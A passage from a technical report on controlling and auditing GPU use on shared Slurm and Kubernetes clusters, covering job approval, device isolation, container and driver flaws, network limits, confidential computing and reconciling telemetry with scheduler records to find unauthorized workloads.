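For large jobs, the operator can require approval from someone other than the submitter. This is the most direct check on what a job is for, because the approver can read the code and ask questions. It also helps against stolen passwords, since an intruder would have to deceive or compromise two people.

A site can require approval for large Slurm jobs without a special approval system. It creates a service class for these jobs and sets a flag, provided by SchedMD, that requires each one to name a reservation, a block of computing time that an administrator sets aside. The administrator creates the reservation only after someone else has approved the job. In Kueue, an outside program can supply an extra admission check, and Kueue's *Concepts* states that a job starts only when all its checks are ready. But Kueue sets aside the job's quota while it waits. If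 the approver of a 32-GPU job takes four hours to reply, up to 128 GPU-hours may go unused.

The job size that triggers approval matters more than how approval works. At Alibaba, approving every request for more than eight GPUs (about 1,600 a day) would take 53 hours of work a day at two minutes each, and two minutes is too short for a proper review. With a threshold of several hundred GPUs, reviewers could look at each job properly, but all the jobs in the 64-GPU example would start without review. A sensible compromise is to review individual jobs only when they are very large, and otherwise to review a project's total use each time it passes a set amount. This also covers a large computation split into many small jobs.

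An approval has to cover a specific job, including its code, image digest, number of GPUs and time limit. If any of these changes, the job needs a new approval. Administrators should also need approval to change quotas or service classes, because Slurm applies such changes immediately. Otherwise, an administrator could raise a limit, run a job and lower the limit again.

### What the checks cost researchers

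The main drawback of these controls is delay. If approval takes one working day, a researcher who runs five large experiments, each based on the result of the last, waits five working days. For a company racing to train a model, that delay may cost more than any plausible amount of unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. An automatic check also slows researchers down if it often rejects legitimate work, because they have to find out why and submit again.

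People tend to work around rules that slow them down. A new team member who is waiting for an account may borrow a colleague's. The cluster then records both people's jobs under one user, so a sudden change in what that user runs no longer suggests a stolen password. Creating accounts quickly therefore improves security, and an operator that wants to eliminate shared accounts should find out how long new users wait for their own.

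Standing exemptions cause a similar problem. An operator may exempt a team from image signing to meet a deadline, then forget to end the exemption. Some exemptions are necessary, because a failed approval service shouldn't block an urgent repair. Kubernetes lets users attach an emergency request and a ticket number to a job, but it doesn't verify either, so the image-checking service has to look up the ticket. Each exemption should have a named owner and an expiry date.

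Some operators usually contact users before cancelling their jobs. CLAAUDIA, the team that runs a GPU cluster at Aalborg University in Denmark, welcomes experiments by users who are still learning. Its *Fair usage* says that staff contact anyone who appears to be breaking the rules and generally don't cancel a job without its owner's permission, though they can if the job endangers the service. This policy is reasonable where most violations are mistakes, but it would give an intruder extra time, particularly if staff wrote to the stolen account.

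CLAAUDIA bans interactive sessions, in which a user holds a GPU and types commands occasionally, because they waste capacity. Instead, it asks users to submit a script with a clear start and end. A reviewer can also read a script before the job starts.

### Who can use spare capacity

Most operators would rather let someone use idle GPUs than leave them empty. Three scheduling methods determine who gets them.

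Fair-share scheduling ranks waiting jobs partly by how much each project has recently used compared with its assigned share. It doesn't refuse any jobs, so even the lowest-ranked one can start right away if the cluster has idle GPUs.

Backfill lets a small job start ahead of larger ones in the queue if it won't delay them. Suppose 32 GPUs are free and a higher-priority job will need them in six hours. A 16-GPU job with a four-hour limit can run in the gap, but one with an eight-hour limit has to wait. SchedMD notes that backfill depends on reasonably accurate time limits, because Slurm uses them to predict when running jobs will end. An unauthorized job can easily be short and small enough to benefit from backfill.

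Preemptible jobs use idle GPUs until a higher-priority job needs them. Slurm can cancel, requeue or suspend a preemptible job, according to SchedMD's *Preemption*. At DESY, a German research center for particle accelerators, some groups have their own partitions, and jobs there can terminate jobs in the shared partitions. Kueue similarly lets jobs borrow unused quota, but by default the lender can't evict those jobs to get its quota back.

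A large training job loses any work since its last checkpoint when it is preempted, but preemption hardly affects mining. Other users also have less reason to complain about a job that gives way to theirs, so an unauthorized job may attract the least attention in a low-priority queue.

Budgets may not help there, because Slurm can multiply the usage it records by a factor for each service class. If the factor is zero, jobs in that class don't count against the project's GPU-minute budget. This encourages people to use idle GPUs, but it removes the ceiling of 21,504 GPU-hours. The operator can instead count usage at a reduced rate. At a quarter of the normal rate, the mining job in the example would use 200 GPU-hours of the project's budget instead of 800, and the project could run at most 86,016 GPU-hours in that class. A cap on each user's simultaneous jobs, like the limit of ten in the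 AWS Labs example, restricts how quickly one account can use those hours.

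## What stops a program from using a GPU without the scheduler?

Scheduling limits apply only to jobs submitted to the scheduler. They do not stop a user from starting a program directly on a compute node, or a job from using more GPUs than the scheduler assigned to it. The operating system and container software on each node have to prevent both, and several of the necessary settings are off by default.

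### Control groups

If Slurm assigns a job two of the eight GPUs on a node, it passes the job their numbers in an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. According to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on GPUs, uses this variable to choose its GPUs. This keeps ordinary jobs from using each other's GPUs, but the variable doesn't restrict access, because a program can change or ignore it.

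The actual restriction comes from control groups, a Linux feature that limits what a set of processes can use. Linux represents each GPU as a file that a process has to open to use the GPU. Slurm can put the job in a control group whose processes can open only the files for its two GPUs. Any program the job starts is in the same group, so it can't use the other six GPUs either.

Slurm applies this restriction only if an administrator turns on the ConstrainDevices setting, which is off by default, according to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf*. The administrator generally also has to list each GPU's file in Slurm's configuration, according to Arch Linux's copy of the Slurm manual, *gres.conf(5)*. In April 2025, a user asked on Slurm's mailing list why a test program could still use a GPU despite the control group limits. The advice in *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm* (2025) was to turn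 on ConstrainDevices and restart Slurm's program on the nodes.

This mistake is easy to miss because ordinary jobs follow the environment variable and never touch the other GPUs. An operator can test for it by submitting a job that requests one GPU and checking that the job finds only one through NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which ignores the variable.

Slurm also has to manage every GPU in the server. If automatic detection is on and finds a GPU missing from the configuration, Slurm takes the node out of service. An administrator who turns detection off can list only some of the GPUs, and Slurm then has no record of the others. Slurm can also record the wrong GPU for a job, because Linux and NVML number GPUs differently and the match between them can change when a machine restarts. SchedMD says that only a check after each restart can guarantee which device file belongs to which GPU.

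### Remote logins to compute nodes

Researchers often log in to a compute node over SSH to check on their jobs. If the node accepts any valid key, they can also start a program there without submitting a job.

Slurm includes a login module that stops users from bypassing the scheduler to use a GPU. It refuses users who have no job running on the node and places everyone else's session inside their job, so the job's GPU restrictions apply to the session and Slurm ends it when the job ends. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* lists the settings the module needs, including one that must be in place before a job starts. An older module only refuses logins from users without a job on the node. SchedMD staff noted in *Ticket 4122*, a support exchange with a customer, that it doesn't control which GPUs a user can reach once logged in.

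The newer module isn't always on. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, offers a version of Slurm that runs on Kubernetes. As of December 2026, its compute nodes accept SSH by default, but customers have to set up the module themselves. Until they do, any user with an SSH key on the system can log in to any compute node and start work that Slurm doesn't account for.

Even when it is on, the module has a few weak points:

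- SchedMD's and CoreWeave's example configurations let the login proceed if the module's file is missing. This avoids locking everyone out during a storage failure, but it also means that a faulty update can silently remove the check.
- If a user has several jobs on a node and the module can't tell which one the session came from, it picks the newest by default. The session's GPU use may then appear under the wrong job. A stricter setting refuses the login.
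- SchedMD warns that multi-factor authentication may stop the module from placing sessions in jobs. A site can ask for the second factor at the login node instead and use keys from there on.

After every update, the operator should test that an account with no job on a node cannot log in to it.

### Scripts before and after each job

Before a job starts, Slurm can run a script on the node to check that no unexpected program is using the assigned GPUs. After the job, the cleanup script can kill leftover processes and reset the GPUs. Slurm gives both scripts the list of the job's GPUs, so on a shared node they can avoid disturbing GPUs assigned to other people. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also suggests using the cleanup script to scan for unauthorized access.

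If either script fails, Slurm takes the node out of service. If the first one fails, Slurm also returns the job to the queue, normally on hold, according to SchedMD. Taking the node out of service is safer than letting it accept work after failing its checks, but a bug in the script could quickly disable a large part of the cluster. SchedMD advises keeping the scripts short because slow ones delay jobs.

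By default, the first script runs on a node only when the job launches something there through Slurm. If a job reserves four nodes and launches work on one, the script never runs on the other three. An administrator can make it run on every node as soon as Slurm assigns the nodes to the job. The script that runs after the job always runs on every assigned node. Slurm can also run scripts under the user's own ID, but these are unsuitable for security checks because the user may be able to interfere with them.

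No script runs while a node is idle. A program that someone starts there can use the GPUs until the next job arrives, which could take days on a half-empty cluster. Idle nodes therefore need checks on a timer as well.

### GPUs inside containers

On a Kubernetes cluster, a program called a device plugin runs on every GPU node and reports how many GPUs the node has. In an example from Kubernetes' *Device Plugins*, a pod requests two devices, and Kubernetes can place it only on a node that can supply both. The plugin then helps make the assigned devices available inside the container. It can also prepare them first, such as by clearing the GPU's memory, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-3573*.

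NVIDIA's container software has also long accepted an environment variable that lists the GPUs a container should see, and an image can set this variable to "all". Anyscale's *Troubleshoot GPU visibility in pods* describes pods that requested one GPU but could see all eight on the node. The usual causes are an image that sets the variable to "all", a pod that requests no GPU, and a faulty device plugin or container setup. NVIDIA warned in the documentation for an older version of its plugin that a container based on NVIDIA's images would see every GPU if it requested none.

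A pod that requests no GPUs doesn't count against its project's GPU quota, even if it uses all eight GPUs on its node.

One remedy is to ignore the variable when it comes from an ordinary container. Bottlerocket, Amazon's Linux system for running containers, does this by default (*nvidia-container-runtime*). NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs and manages NVIDIA's software on Kubernetes, changed the method in version 25.10.0. The container software now adds the assigned GPUs through a standard device specification. SUSE's *GPU Operators* lists three settings that administrators once needed for proper isolation but no longer have to add.

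Monitoring programs still need access to every GPU on a node without Kubernetes assigning the GPUs to them. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* calls these programs GPU management containers and recommends that only they use the old variable. If an optional plugin is turned on, version 26.7.0 accepts such requests only from approved namespaces, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. By default, only the GPU Operator's namespace is approved, so very few people should be able to create pods there. Clusters without the plugin need an admission rule that enforces the same restriction.

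### Containers with too many privileges

A privileged container can do almost anything root can do on the node, including opening every GPU's device file. People usually request privileged mode to get rid of a permission error, and the setting then stays in the configuration for years. A container that can write to the node's own files or send commands to the node's container runtime is about as dangerous.

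Kubernetes has a built-in admission check that rejects such containers. An administrator turns it on for each namespace, and it should apply to all of them except the few that hold system software. When a researcher needs one extra permission, perhaps for a fast network card, the operator can grant that permission alone.

User namespaces would limit the damage further. With this Linux feature, a process can be root inside its container but an ordinary user on the node. NVIDIA listed it as unsupported for GPU pods in version 26.3.1, and the notes for the next three releases don't mention a fix. On those versions, the cluster operator has to rely more on keeping root out of containers.

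### Services that accept jobs without a login

The open Ray clusters in the ShadowRay campaigns are the best-known example of this gap. Control groups are only a partial defence. If an approved job holds 64 GPUs and runs a service that accepts programs from anyone, a stranger's program can use all 64 without breaking any rule on the node, because Linux and Slurm treat it as part of the approved job.

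Requiring a login and blocking public access, the fix for Ray, suits any service that accepts code. But users start many of these services themselves, especially notebooks, so a written rule isn't enough. The operator can scan its address range from outside the network every day and close any unexpected services it finds. It should repeat the scan from an ordinary compute node, because an intruder who already has an account starts from there.

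### Flaws in container and driver software

Correct settings don't help if the software that applies them has a flaw. On July 15, 2025, NVIDIA published a fix for CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that connects containers to its GPUs. NVIDIA rated it critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, in a bulletin reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025). Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw.

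*NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, explains that a malicious container could gain root on its node and then read, steal or change the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. With root, an intruder could also use all eight of the node's GPUs, regardless of which ones the scheduler had assigned, and alter the node's logs.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on May 17 and published the technical details on July 17, two days after the fix. Many clusters can't update in two days if they wait for nodes to become free. With Meta's seven-day limit on jobs, for example, some nodes could still be busy five days after the details were published. Their operators have to interrupt jobs or use a temporary measure. For this flaw, NVIDIA offered a setting that turned off the affected feature. Wiz advised starting with nodes that run images from untrusted or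 public sources, and pointed out that a node could be at risk even without an internet connection.

Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and another became public on July 1, 2026. Amazon Linux 2023 received the fix for the 2026 flaw on July 20, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), so operators that depended on that package had to wait 19 days. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards for ease of use and deployment. Operators should therefore plan for a serious flaw in this software about once a year and decide beforehand who may interrupt running jobs to fix it.

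Drivers have flaws too. A post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, asks whether servers with no outside connection need the fix for a driver flaw from May 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, but every user of a shared cluster can do that, so having no outside connection is a poor reason to skip the update.

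Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine, between customers who don't trust each other. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program that escapes from its container is still inside that customer's virtual machine. Giving each customer whole servers is simpler, but it wastes capacity when a customer needs only one or two GPUs.

### Administrators and emergency access

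Slurm's login module always admits root, even before it reads Slurm's configuration. Sites can also use a second module to admit named administrators. If Slurm's module runs first, it places administrators who have a job on the node inside that job, and the second module admits the rest. If the second module runs first, administrators skip Slurm's check. Running Slurm's module first leaves a better record, but in either order Slurm doesn't control administrators who have no job on the node.

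Administrators need this access to repair nodes on which Slurm has stopped working. But much of their routine work, such as testing a replaced GPU, can run as an ordinary job under a maintenance account, which makes unauthorized programs easier to detect. On a cluster with 3,000 nodes, if staff test 1 percent of them on a given day without using the scheduler, 30 nodes will show GPU activity that matches no job. Staff will soon learn to ignore alerts about such activity, and would mistake an intruder's program for another repair.

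Many organizations keep powerful "break-glass" accounts that staff are meant to use only in emergencies. These accounts have to work when the usual login and approval systems are down, so requiring approval beforehand may be impossible. Instead, using one should immediately alert several people, and a separate system should record the session. The access should expire after a few hours, and someone other than the user should then review what happened and replace the password or key. If staff use the account every week, the operator should find out what they can't do without it, because it has become an ordinary administrator account with weaker controls.

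None of these measures stops a determined administrator with root access from bypassing the scheduler, but they make it harder to do so secretly, as long as the administrator can't also change the alerts or delete the recordings.

### Network limits

A job that gets past every control on the node may still be of little use to an intruder if it can't communicate outside the cluster. Mining software has to connect to its pool to earn anything, a thief has to get stolen data out, and someone selling answers from a stolen model has to receive customers' questions.

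The safest rule for compute nodes is to block all outbound connections except those to approved addresses. Most training jobs can run under this rule if the operator keeps up-to-date internal copies of common software packages and gives users a separate way to bring in datasets. Approving an entire public code-sharing site is risky because anyone can put files there, as the ShadowRay attackers did.

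Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster helps protect model weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it out takes about 23 minutes at 100 megabytes a second but about 39 hours at one megabyte a second, which gives staff much more time to notice. The limit also has to cover login nodes, because they share storage with the compute nodes. A job can write a file to that storage, and its owner can then download it from a login node.

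Network limits do little to stop an employee's private training job while it runs, since it may not need an outside connection.

The network rules should be on equipment outside the node, since an intruder with root can remove any firewall on the node. Software updates can also accidentally widen a container's network access. Version 26.3.3 of the GPU Operator fixed a fault that had given GPU containers access to network interfaces that NVIDIA hadn't intended them to use.

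Management networks need even stricter separation. Compute nodes shouldn't be able to reach the controllers that can reinstall other servers, or the machines that store logs. Otherwise, an attacker who compromises one node could gain control of the whole cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24260* similarly recommends that only trusted networks have access to the interfaces for managing containers. The separation can't be complete, because Slurm's programs have to exchange messages, but the operator can block all other connections.

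### Sharing one GPU between jobs

A small inference job may need only part of a GPU, and the operator can let several jobs share one. Methods of sharing a GPU differ a lot in how well they separate the jobs.

| Method | Separation between jobs |
|---|---|
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Up to seven isolated parts, each of which Slurm can assign like a whole GPU |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Programs from one user run together; different users take turns |
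| Time-slicing | Jobs take turns, without memory or fault isolation |
| Sharding in Slurm | Several jobs have access to the same GPU, with nothing to keep them apart |

MIG is the only one of these sharing methods that suits users who don't trust each other. Slurm can apply control groups to MIG partitions, so a job with one-seventh of a GPU can't open the rest. Bottlerocket leaves time-slicing off by default. With ten slices per GPU, a node with eight GPUs would appear to Kubernetes to have 80. Time-slicing is convenient for small tests but doesn't protect anyone's data. Slurm can limit how much GPU memory each shard uses, but this requires a recent Linux kernel and a driver that supports the feature. On GPUs without this support, Slurm still schedules the shards but doesn't enforce the limit.

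Partitioning a GPU with MIG makes it harder to monitor. SchedMD says Slurm can't record GPU utilization or memory for jobs on MIG partitions because NVML doesn't report utilization for them. The job record still shows who had the partition and for how long, but not whether they used it. NVIDIA's *DCGM User Guide* has a section on MIG metrics, so an operator can collect readings with DCGM, the company's data center monitoring tool, and should do so before opening partitioned GPUs to users.

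### Confidential computing

The protections so far assume that the operator may look at everything. Confidential computing is meant for tenants who may not want the operator to see their valuable model weights. The processor encrypts the memory of the tenant's virtual machine, and the GPU protects the data it receives, so even an administrator with root on the server can't read either. NVIDIA's *HCC Whitepaper v1.0* describes a setup for the H100 GPU in which the virtual machine obtains signed evidence that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured (attestation) before starting work. NVIDIA also supports a protected mode for eight GPUs together, so a tenant can use a whole server this way.

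Confidential computing would limit what a thief gains from an escape like the one Wiz found, and it protects tenants from a dishonest administrator. But it gives the same privacy to tenants who break the operator's rules.

Under full encryption, an operator loses access to the GPU's performance counters, which record in detail how its parts are working. A forum answer in *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, about the related H800 GPU, distinguishes full encryption from a developer mode that opens these counters to profilers, the tools used to find out why a program is slow. The developer mode is for testing, so an operator can't have both full confidentiality for a tenant and these counters.

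Detailed performance counters can reveal something about another user's computation, which is a good reason to restrict access to them. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* notes that administrators or driver updates may deny regular users access for security reasons, even on ordinary GPUs. Outside confidential mode, the operator's monitoring can still read the counters as root, but confidential mode blocks the operator too.

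Power, temperature and overall utilization are separate from the profilers' counters, but the software that normally reads them also runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, because that machine controls the GPU. The operator gets these values only if the tenant passes them on, and the tenant could forge them. From outside, the operator can still measure how much electricity the whole server draws and how much data it sends. It also knows who rented the server and for how long. The operator can tell from these readings that a server is busy, but can learn much less about what it is computing.

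Attestation can restore some of what the operator loses. If the operator and tenant agree on a software image beforehand, signed evidence can show the operator that the tenant's machine started from it. But as with signed container images, this reveals little about the scripts the tenant then runs.

NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* gives "on" as the default mode for the whole cluster, but an operator can override it on individual nodes with a label. A company that runs its own staff's jobs should normally set the mode to "off" and keep the detailed readings, since its main concern is what those jobs are doing. A cloud provider has more reason to offer confidential nodes, but it should more carefully check the identity of the tenants who use them, because it will have fewer ways to notice misuse later.

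## How is GPU use accounted for and audited?

A cluster normally keeps several records of its use. They come from different machines and often from different departments, so a program missing from one record may still appear in another. Auditors compare the records to look for unauthorized workloads.

### Five separate records

| Record | What it measures | How often | Who can alter it | What it misses |
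|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | Who held how many GPUs, and when | At the start and end of each job, with readings in between | Slurm operators and database administrators | Programs started without the scheduler |
| GPU telemetry | Each GPU's utilization, memory, power and temperature | From once a minute to ten times a second | Anyone with root on the node | Which job was responsible, unless the operator adds this |
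| Cloud bill | Hours of rented machines, by type and account | Usually daily, with a final monthly total | The cloud provider | What the machines computed |
| Power meters | Electricity used by a server, rack or building | From every second to once a month | Staff who run the building's systems | Which job or user drew the power |
| Hardware inventory | Which GPUs the operator owns and where they are | When staff install, move or scrap equipment | Staff who maintain the list | Anything that nobody entered |

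Slurm's accounting may leave out GPUs until an administrator lists them as a resource to track. In the SchedMD support exchange *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, a customer got GPU figures only after doing this and restarting Slurm's central manager. Slurm's documentation recommends listing both GPUs in general and each GPU model, because otherwise a request that names no model won't appear in the GPU totals. SchedMD says another setting lets a site enforce limits without storing any job records. A site that uses it can refuse an oversized job but can't later find out who ran which jobs.

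Summary reports can also differ from the records of individual jobs. Slurm's reporting tool includes time that administrators set aside in reservations, while its job accounting tool doesn't, as Arildsen and Salk discussed in *Getting usage reporting from sacct/sreport* (2023), an exchange on Slurm's mailing list. According to Ubuntu's copy of the Slurm manual, a node with an active reservation counts as allocated. Servers reserved for a week-long course would look fully used even if no student ran a job, so an auditor should start from the individual job records.

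NVIDIA notes that its monitoring software collects telemetry continuously, without marking where one job ends and the next begins, so the operator has to add that information. NVIDIA's *Job Statistics* describes a script that runs before each job and passes the job's ID to the monitoring software. Princeton University's *GPU Job Statistics* describes another method, in which scripts write the job ID and user ID to a file for each GPU and the monitoring program attaches both to its readings. Princeton warns that this method doesn't suit clusters where several jobs share a GPU.

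Collecting detailed telemetry uses little CPU capacity or storage. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes readings taken every second from 756 GPUs on an academic cluster for 31 days. The collection program used less than 0.05 percent of each server's CPU capacity and produced 20 to 100 megabytes of compressed data per server per day. At that rate, 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each would produce at most 125 gigabytes a day.

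### Reserved and busy GPU-hours

A job that holds 16 GPUs for ten hours takes up 160 reserved GPU-hours, which other people can't use. If the job spends the first four hours downloading data, it uses only 96 of those GPU-hours, which are counted as busy.

Whether a GPU counts as busy depends on which counter the operator reads. NVIDIA's standard utilization figure is the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all. A GPU contains many small processing units (NVIDIA's A100 has 108), and Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a program occupying just one of them can register as 100 percent utilization. They used a different counter that measures how many units are active.

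The standard GPU utilization figure exaggerates use, which makes it poor for estimating spare capacity but useful to an auditor who wants to know whether anything was running. Other counters have quirks too. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that utilization of the processing units sometimes exceeded the GPU's overall utilization, which they had not expected. Slurm can also store a GPU utilization figure, but Robertson (2024), in *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, couldn't find documentation of its units. Operators should test their counters with a program whose GPU use they already know before using them to accuse anyone.

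Most published figures show a lot of unused capacity:

- Sheinberg and colleagues measured a Princeton research cluster with 319 GPUs for ten days in fall 2024. Jobs used 29 percent of its computing capacity and 16 percent of its GPU memory.
- *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared academic cluster with more than 1,400 GPUs. Average utilization rose from 21.49 to 31.37 percent after the platform introduced a reservation system for its A100s.
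- *NotebookOS* (2025) examines interactive notebook sessions, in which people often hold a GPU while they think or write code. Reserved GPUs were idle more than 81 percent of the time.
- Cast AI, a company that sells software for cutting cloud costs, reported an average of 5 percent across more than 23,000 Kubernetes clusters, in a survey that Zhang and Liao cite. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, about a report with the same average, mentions one organization that reached 49 percent on its H200 GPUs.

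The Cast AI figure deserves some caution because the company sells a remedy for waste and so has a reason to emphasize it. The figures also come from different counters, and some cover only reserved GPUs. Peak readings can be far higher than averages. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) examines jobs running VASP, a materials science program, on the Perlmutter supercomputer. At least 90 percent of them peaked above 82 percent utilization.

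A cluster with low GPU utilization can still have long queues. On the Princeton cluster, the median wait was nearly two hours for a single-GPU job and two days for a multi-GPU job. Much of the unused capacity was in GPUs that other jobs had reserved, so a long queue is weak evidence that a cluster is busy with useful work.

### Matching every busy GPU to a job

Reconciliation combines the records into one account of every GPU:

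1. List every GPU by its unique ID. Each one should either be sending telemetry or have a documented reason for being off.
2. For each minute, mark a GPU as in use if a program is loaded on it or if it draws more power than an idle GPU of that model.
3. Look up which job held that GPU at that minute, and which approved project the job belongs to.
4. Set aside everything that matches.
5. Check the remaining activity against maintenance tickets, health checks and known faults in the records.
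6. Investigate whatever is left, starting with the GPUs that have the longest unexplained use.

The second step counts loaded programs as well as busy ones because a program waiting for work still needs an explanation. Power readings can often reveal a waiting program. Lei and colleagues found that one of their GPUs, an L40S, drew about 110 watts while a loaded program did almost nothing, and about 35 watts after the program ended.

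The third step needs more detail than Slurm's usual accounting output provides. The job record in the support exchange gives the number and model of the job's GPUs, but not which of the server's GPUs they were. Princeton's small files supply this information if the GPU numbers are right. If Slurm and the monitoring program number the GPUs differently, the audit will show an idle GPU with a job and a busy GPU without one. When both appear on the same server at the same time, the auditor should check the numbering before suspecting anyone. Princeton recommends letting Slurm detect the GPUs through NVML, which prevents this mismatch.

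Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and the audit covers 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. The records show the following:

| Category | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Reserved by approved jobs | 5,900,000 |
| Maintenance with a ticket | 100,000 |
| No job or ticket, GPU empty | 1,194,240 |
| No job or ticket, GPU in use | 5,760 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

The 5,760 unexplained GPU-hours are equivalent to eight GPUs, or one typical server, running all month. That is 0.08 percent of the total.

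An auditor can't use the building's electricity meter to detect eight GPUs running unauthorized work all month. A 1 percent error in estimating GPU use from the meter could amount to 72,000 GPU-hours, or 100 GPUs running all month, which is more than twelve times the unauthorized use. But if the auditor sorts the GPUs by unexplained hours, the eight appear at the top of the list with 720 hours each.

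On a busy cluster, the scheduler would normally give a free server to a waiting job long before the month ended, so someone may have marked this server as out of service or never added it to the scheduler.

Even an accurate energy total doesn't show whether the energy went to idle GPUs or busy ones. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the GPUs consumed 74,491 kilowatt-hours, and the researchers attributed 93 percent of that to users' jobs. The other 7 percent averages about 7 kilowatts, which could be 200 idle GPUs drawing 35 watts each or 20 busy ones drawing 350 watts each. Readings from individual GPUs show which it was.

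Small timing errors can add up to more GPU time than the unauthorized work. Suppose the example cluster runs 150,000 jobs in the month with an average of four GPUs each, and differences between clocks leave two unmatched minutes per GPU on each job. That is 20,000 GPU-hours, more than three times the 5,760 used by the unauthorized work. These errors are short and occur at the edges of jobs, while the eight GPUs doing unauthorized work show unbroken activity far from any job. Synchronizing the clocks reduces the errors. The auditor can put the remaining errors in a separate category, but should still total them for each user in case one person has far more than everyone else.

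Readings also have to be frequent enough to catch short programs. A program that runs for ten minutes at a random time has only a one-in-six chance of coinciding with an hourly reading, but a reading every minute will catch it. Missing readings need an explanation. Lei and colleagues discarded samples that they couldn't reliably attribute to a job, and let users opt out of the study. Both choices are reasonable in energy research, but a security audit has to keep the unattributed samples because they could come from unauthorized workloads.

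### Identifying the program behind a job

To find misuse inside an approved job, an auditor needs to know which program the job ran. A cryptographic hash of the program file is more reliable than the file's name, but it changes completely when the user slightly edits or recompiles the program.

Jakobsche and Ciorba tested fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar. The method, borrowed from malware detection, divides a file into pieces according to its content, computes a short code for each piece and joins the codes. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared hashes of the function names in two versions of OpenMalaria, a disease simulation program, and got a score of 79.

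The researchers collected 5,333 program files from 92 software packages on a cluster at the University of Basel. For each file, they hashed the full contents, the readable text and the names of functions and variables. They then trained a classifier on about half the files. The test set included 852 files from packages absent from the training data, and the classifier was supposed to label these "unknown".

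The average F1 score, which combines how often the classifier's labels are right with how many files of each type it finds, was 90 percent. Function and variable names contributed most to the classification, probably because they change less between versions than the rest of the file.

An auditor would care most about the unknown programs, and the classifier was weaker on those. It correctly labeled about 639 of the 852 (75 percent) and misclassified the rest as familiar software. Its "unknown" labels were correct 92 percent of the time, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 56 of the 1,793 familiar files, a false-positive rate of roughly 3 percent. Some errors occurred because the data listed one package under two spellings.

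This early test used only legitimate scientific software that administrators had installed, so it doesn't show how well the method would recognize a disguised mining program. The method also needs a file's function names, which some developers remove. A more serious limitation for AI clusters is that it can't distinguish between Python scripts. Most AI training jobs run the same Python interpreter with different scripts, so they would look alike.

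*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by loading a small piece of code into each new program as it starts. For Python programs, it records which packages are imported and a fuzzy hash of the script. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with SIREN on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with about 12,000 GPUs, between December 2024 and March 2025.

One user had run programs with uninformative names. SIREN's hashes matched one of them perfectly to a known copy of icon, and the libraries icon loads indicate that it is climate software. Exact digests aren't enough to identify programs like icon, because a single user ran 175 different versions of it. Python scripts varied even more. Two users ran 30 processes with one version of Python, using 27 different scripts, so a large change in what a user imports is a better reason to ask questions than a new script.

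XALT, an older tool that many computing centers could use for the same purpose, also loads code into programs as they start. It records each program's running time and libraries, and can track the packages that Python imports. Recording a run takes less than 0.01 seconds. Each site sets filters for which programs to track, because there would otherwise be too many records to handle. An auditor should read those filters first, since a rule that skips certain directories also skips any program a user puts there.

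SIREN misses programs that include all their libraries in a single file. It also misses programs inside containers, because its code file isn't available there, but sites can make the file available in every container. According to its release notes, XALT can track programs in Singularity, a container system common on research clusters. Sites can also observe programs from the operating system's kernel, outside the container, as *denet, A lightweight command-line tool for process monitoring in benchmarking and beyond* (2025) describes.

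A site can compare the records from whichever tool it uses with the list of processes that the driver reports on each GPU. A process that appears on a GPU but has no program record is worth investigating, even if it belongs to an approved job.

Identifying the software may still not show what a job was for. An approved experiment and a private model could both import PyTorch, a common AI library. Slurm can store each job's submission script and environment settings, which give an auditor the names of datasets and output folders. These names often make the purpose clear, and when they don't, the auditor can ask the user. GPU measurements may also indicate the type of computation.

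### Unused GPUs inside approved jobs

An approved job can hold far more GPU time than it uses, so an additional program could run under the same job ID. Lei and colleagues found that, among jobs lasting at least two hours, GPUs had no program loaded for 24 percent of the time that jobs held them. At that rate, the approved jobs in the 10,000-GPU example would hold about 1.4 million GPU-hours with nothing loaded, almost 250 times the 5,760 unexplained GPU-hours.

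Most of this waste is probably innocent. On the Princeton cluster, 1,043 jobs lasted less than a minute and never used their GPUs, and nearly all finished successfully. Sheinberg and colleagues suspect that these were very small tasks or that users requested a GPU by mistake. But jobs that ran for more than eight hours without ever using their GPUs took up 2.15 percent of all reserved GPU time.

The remedy is to return unused GPUs to the scheduler. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) counts a node as idle if GPU utilization stays below 5 percent for 30 minutes. An operator could then warn the user and end the job if nothing changes, with exceptions for jobs that have a long setup stage. The operator should also record when each program starts on each GPU. An auditor can then ask about specific events, such as an unfamiliar program starting on a GPU that has been empty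 for ten hours.

### Shared accounts and missing equipment

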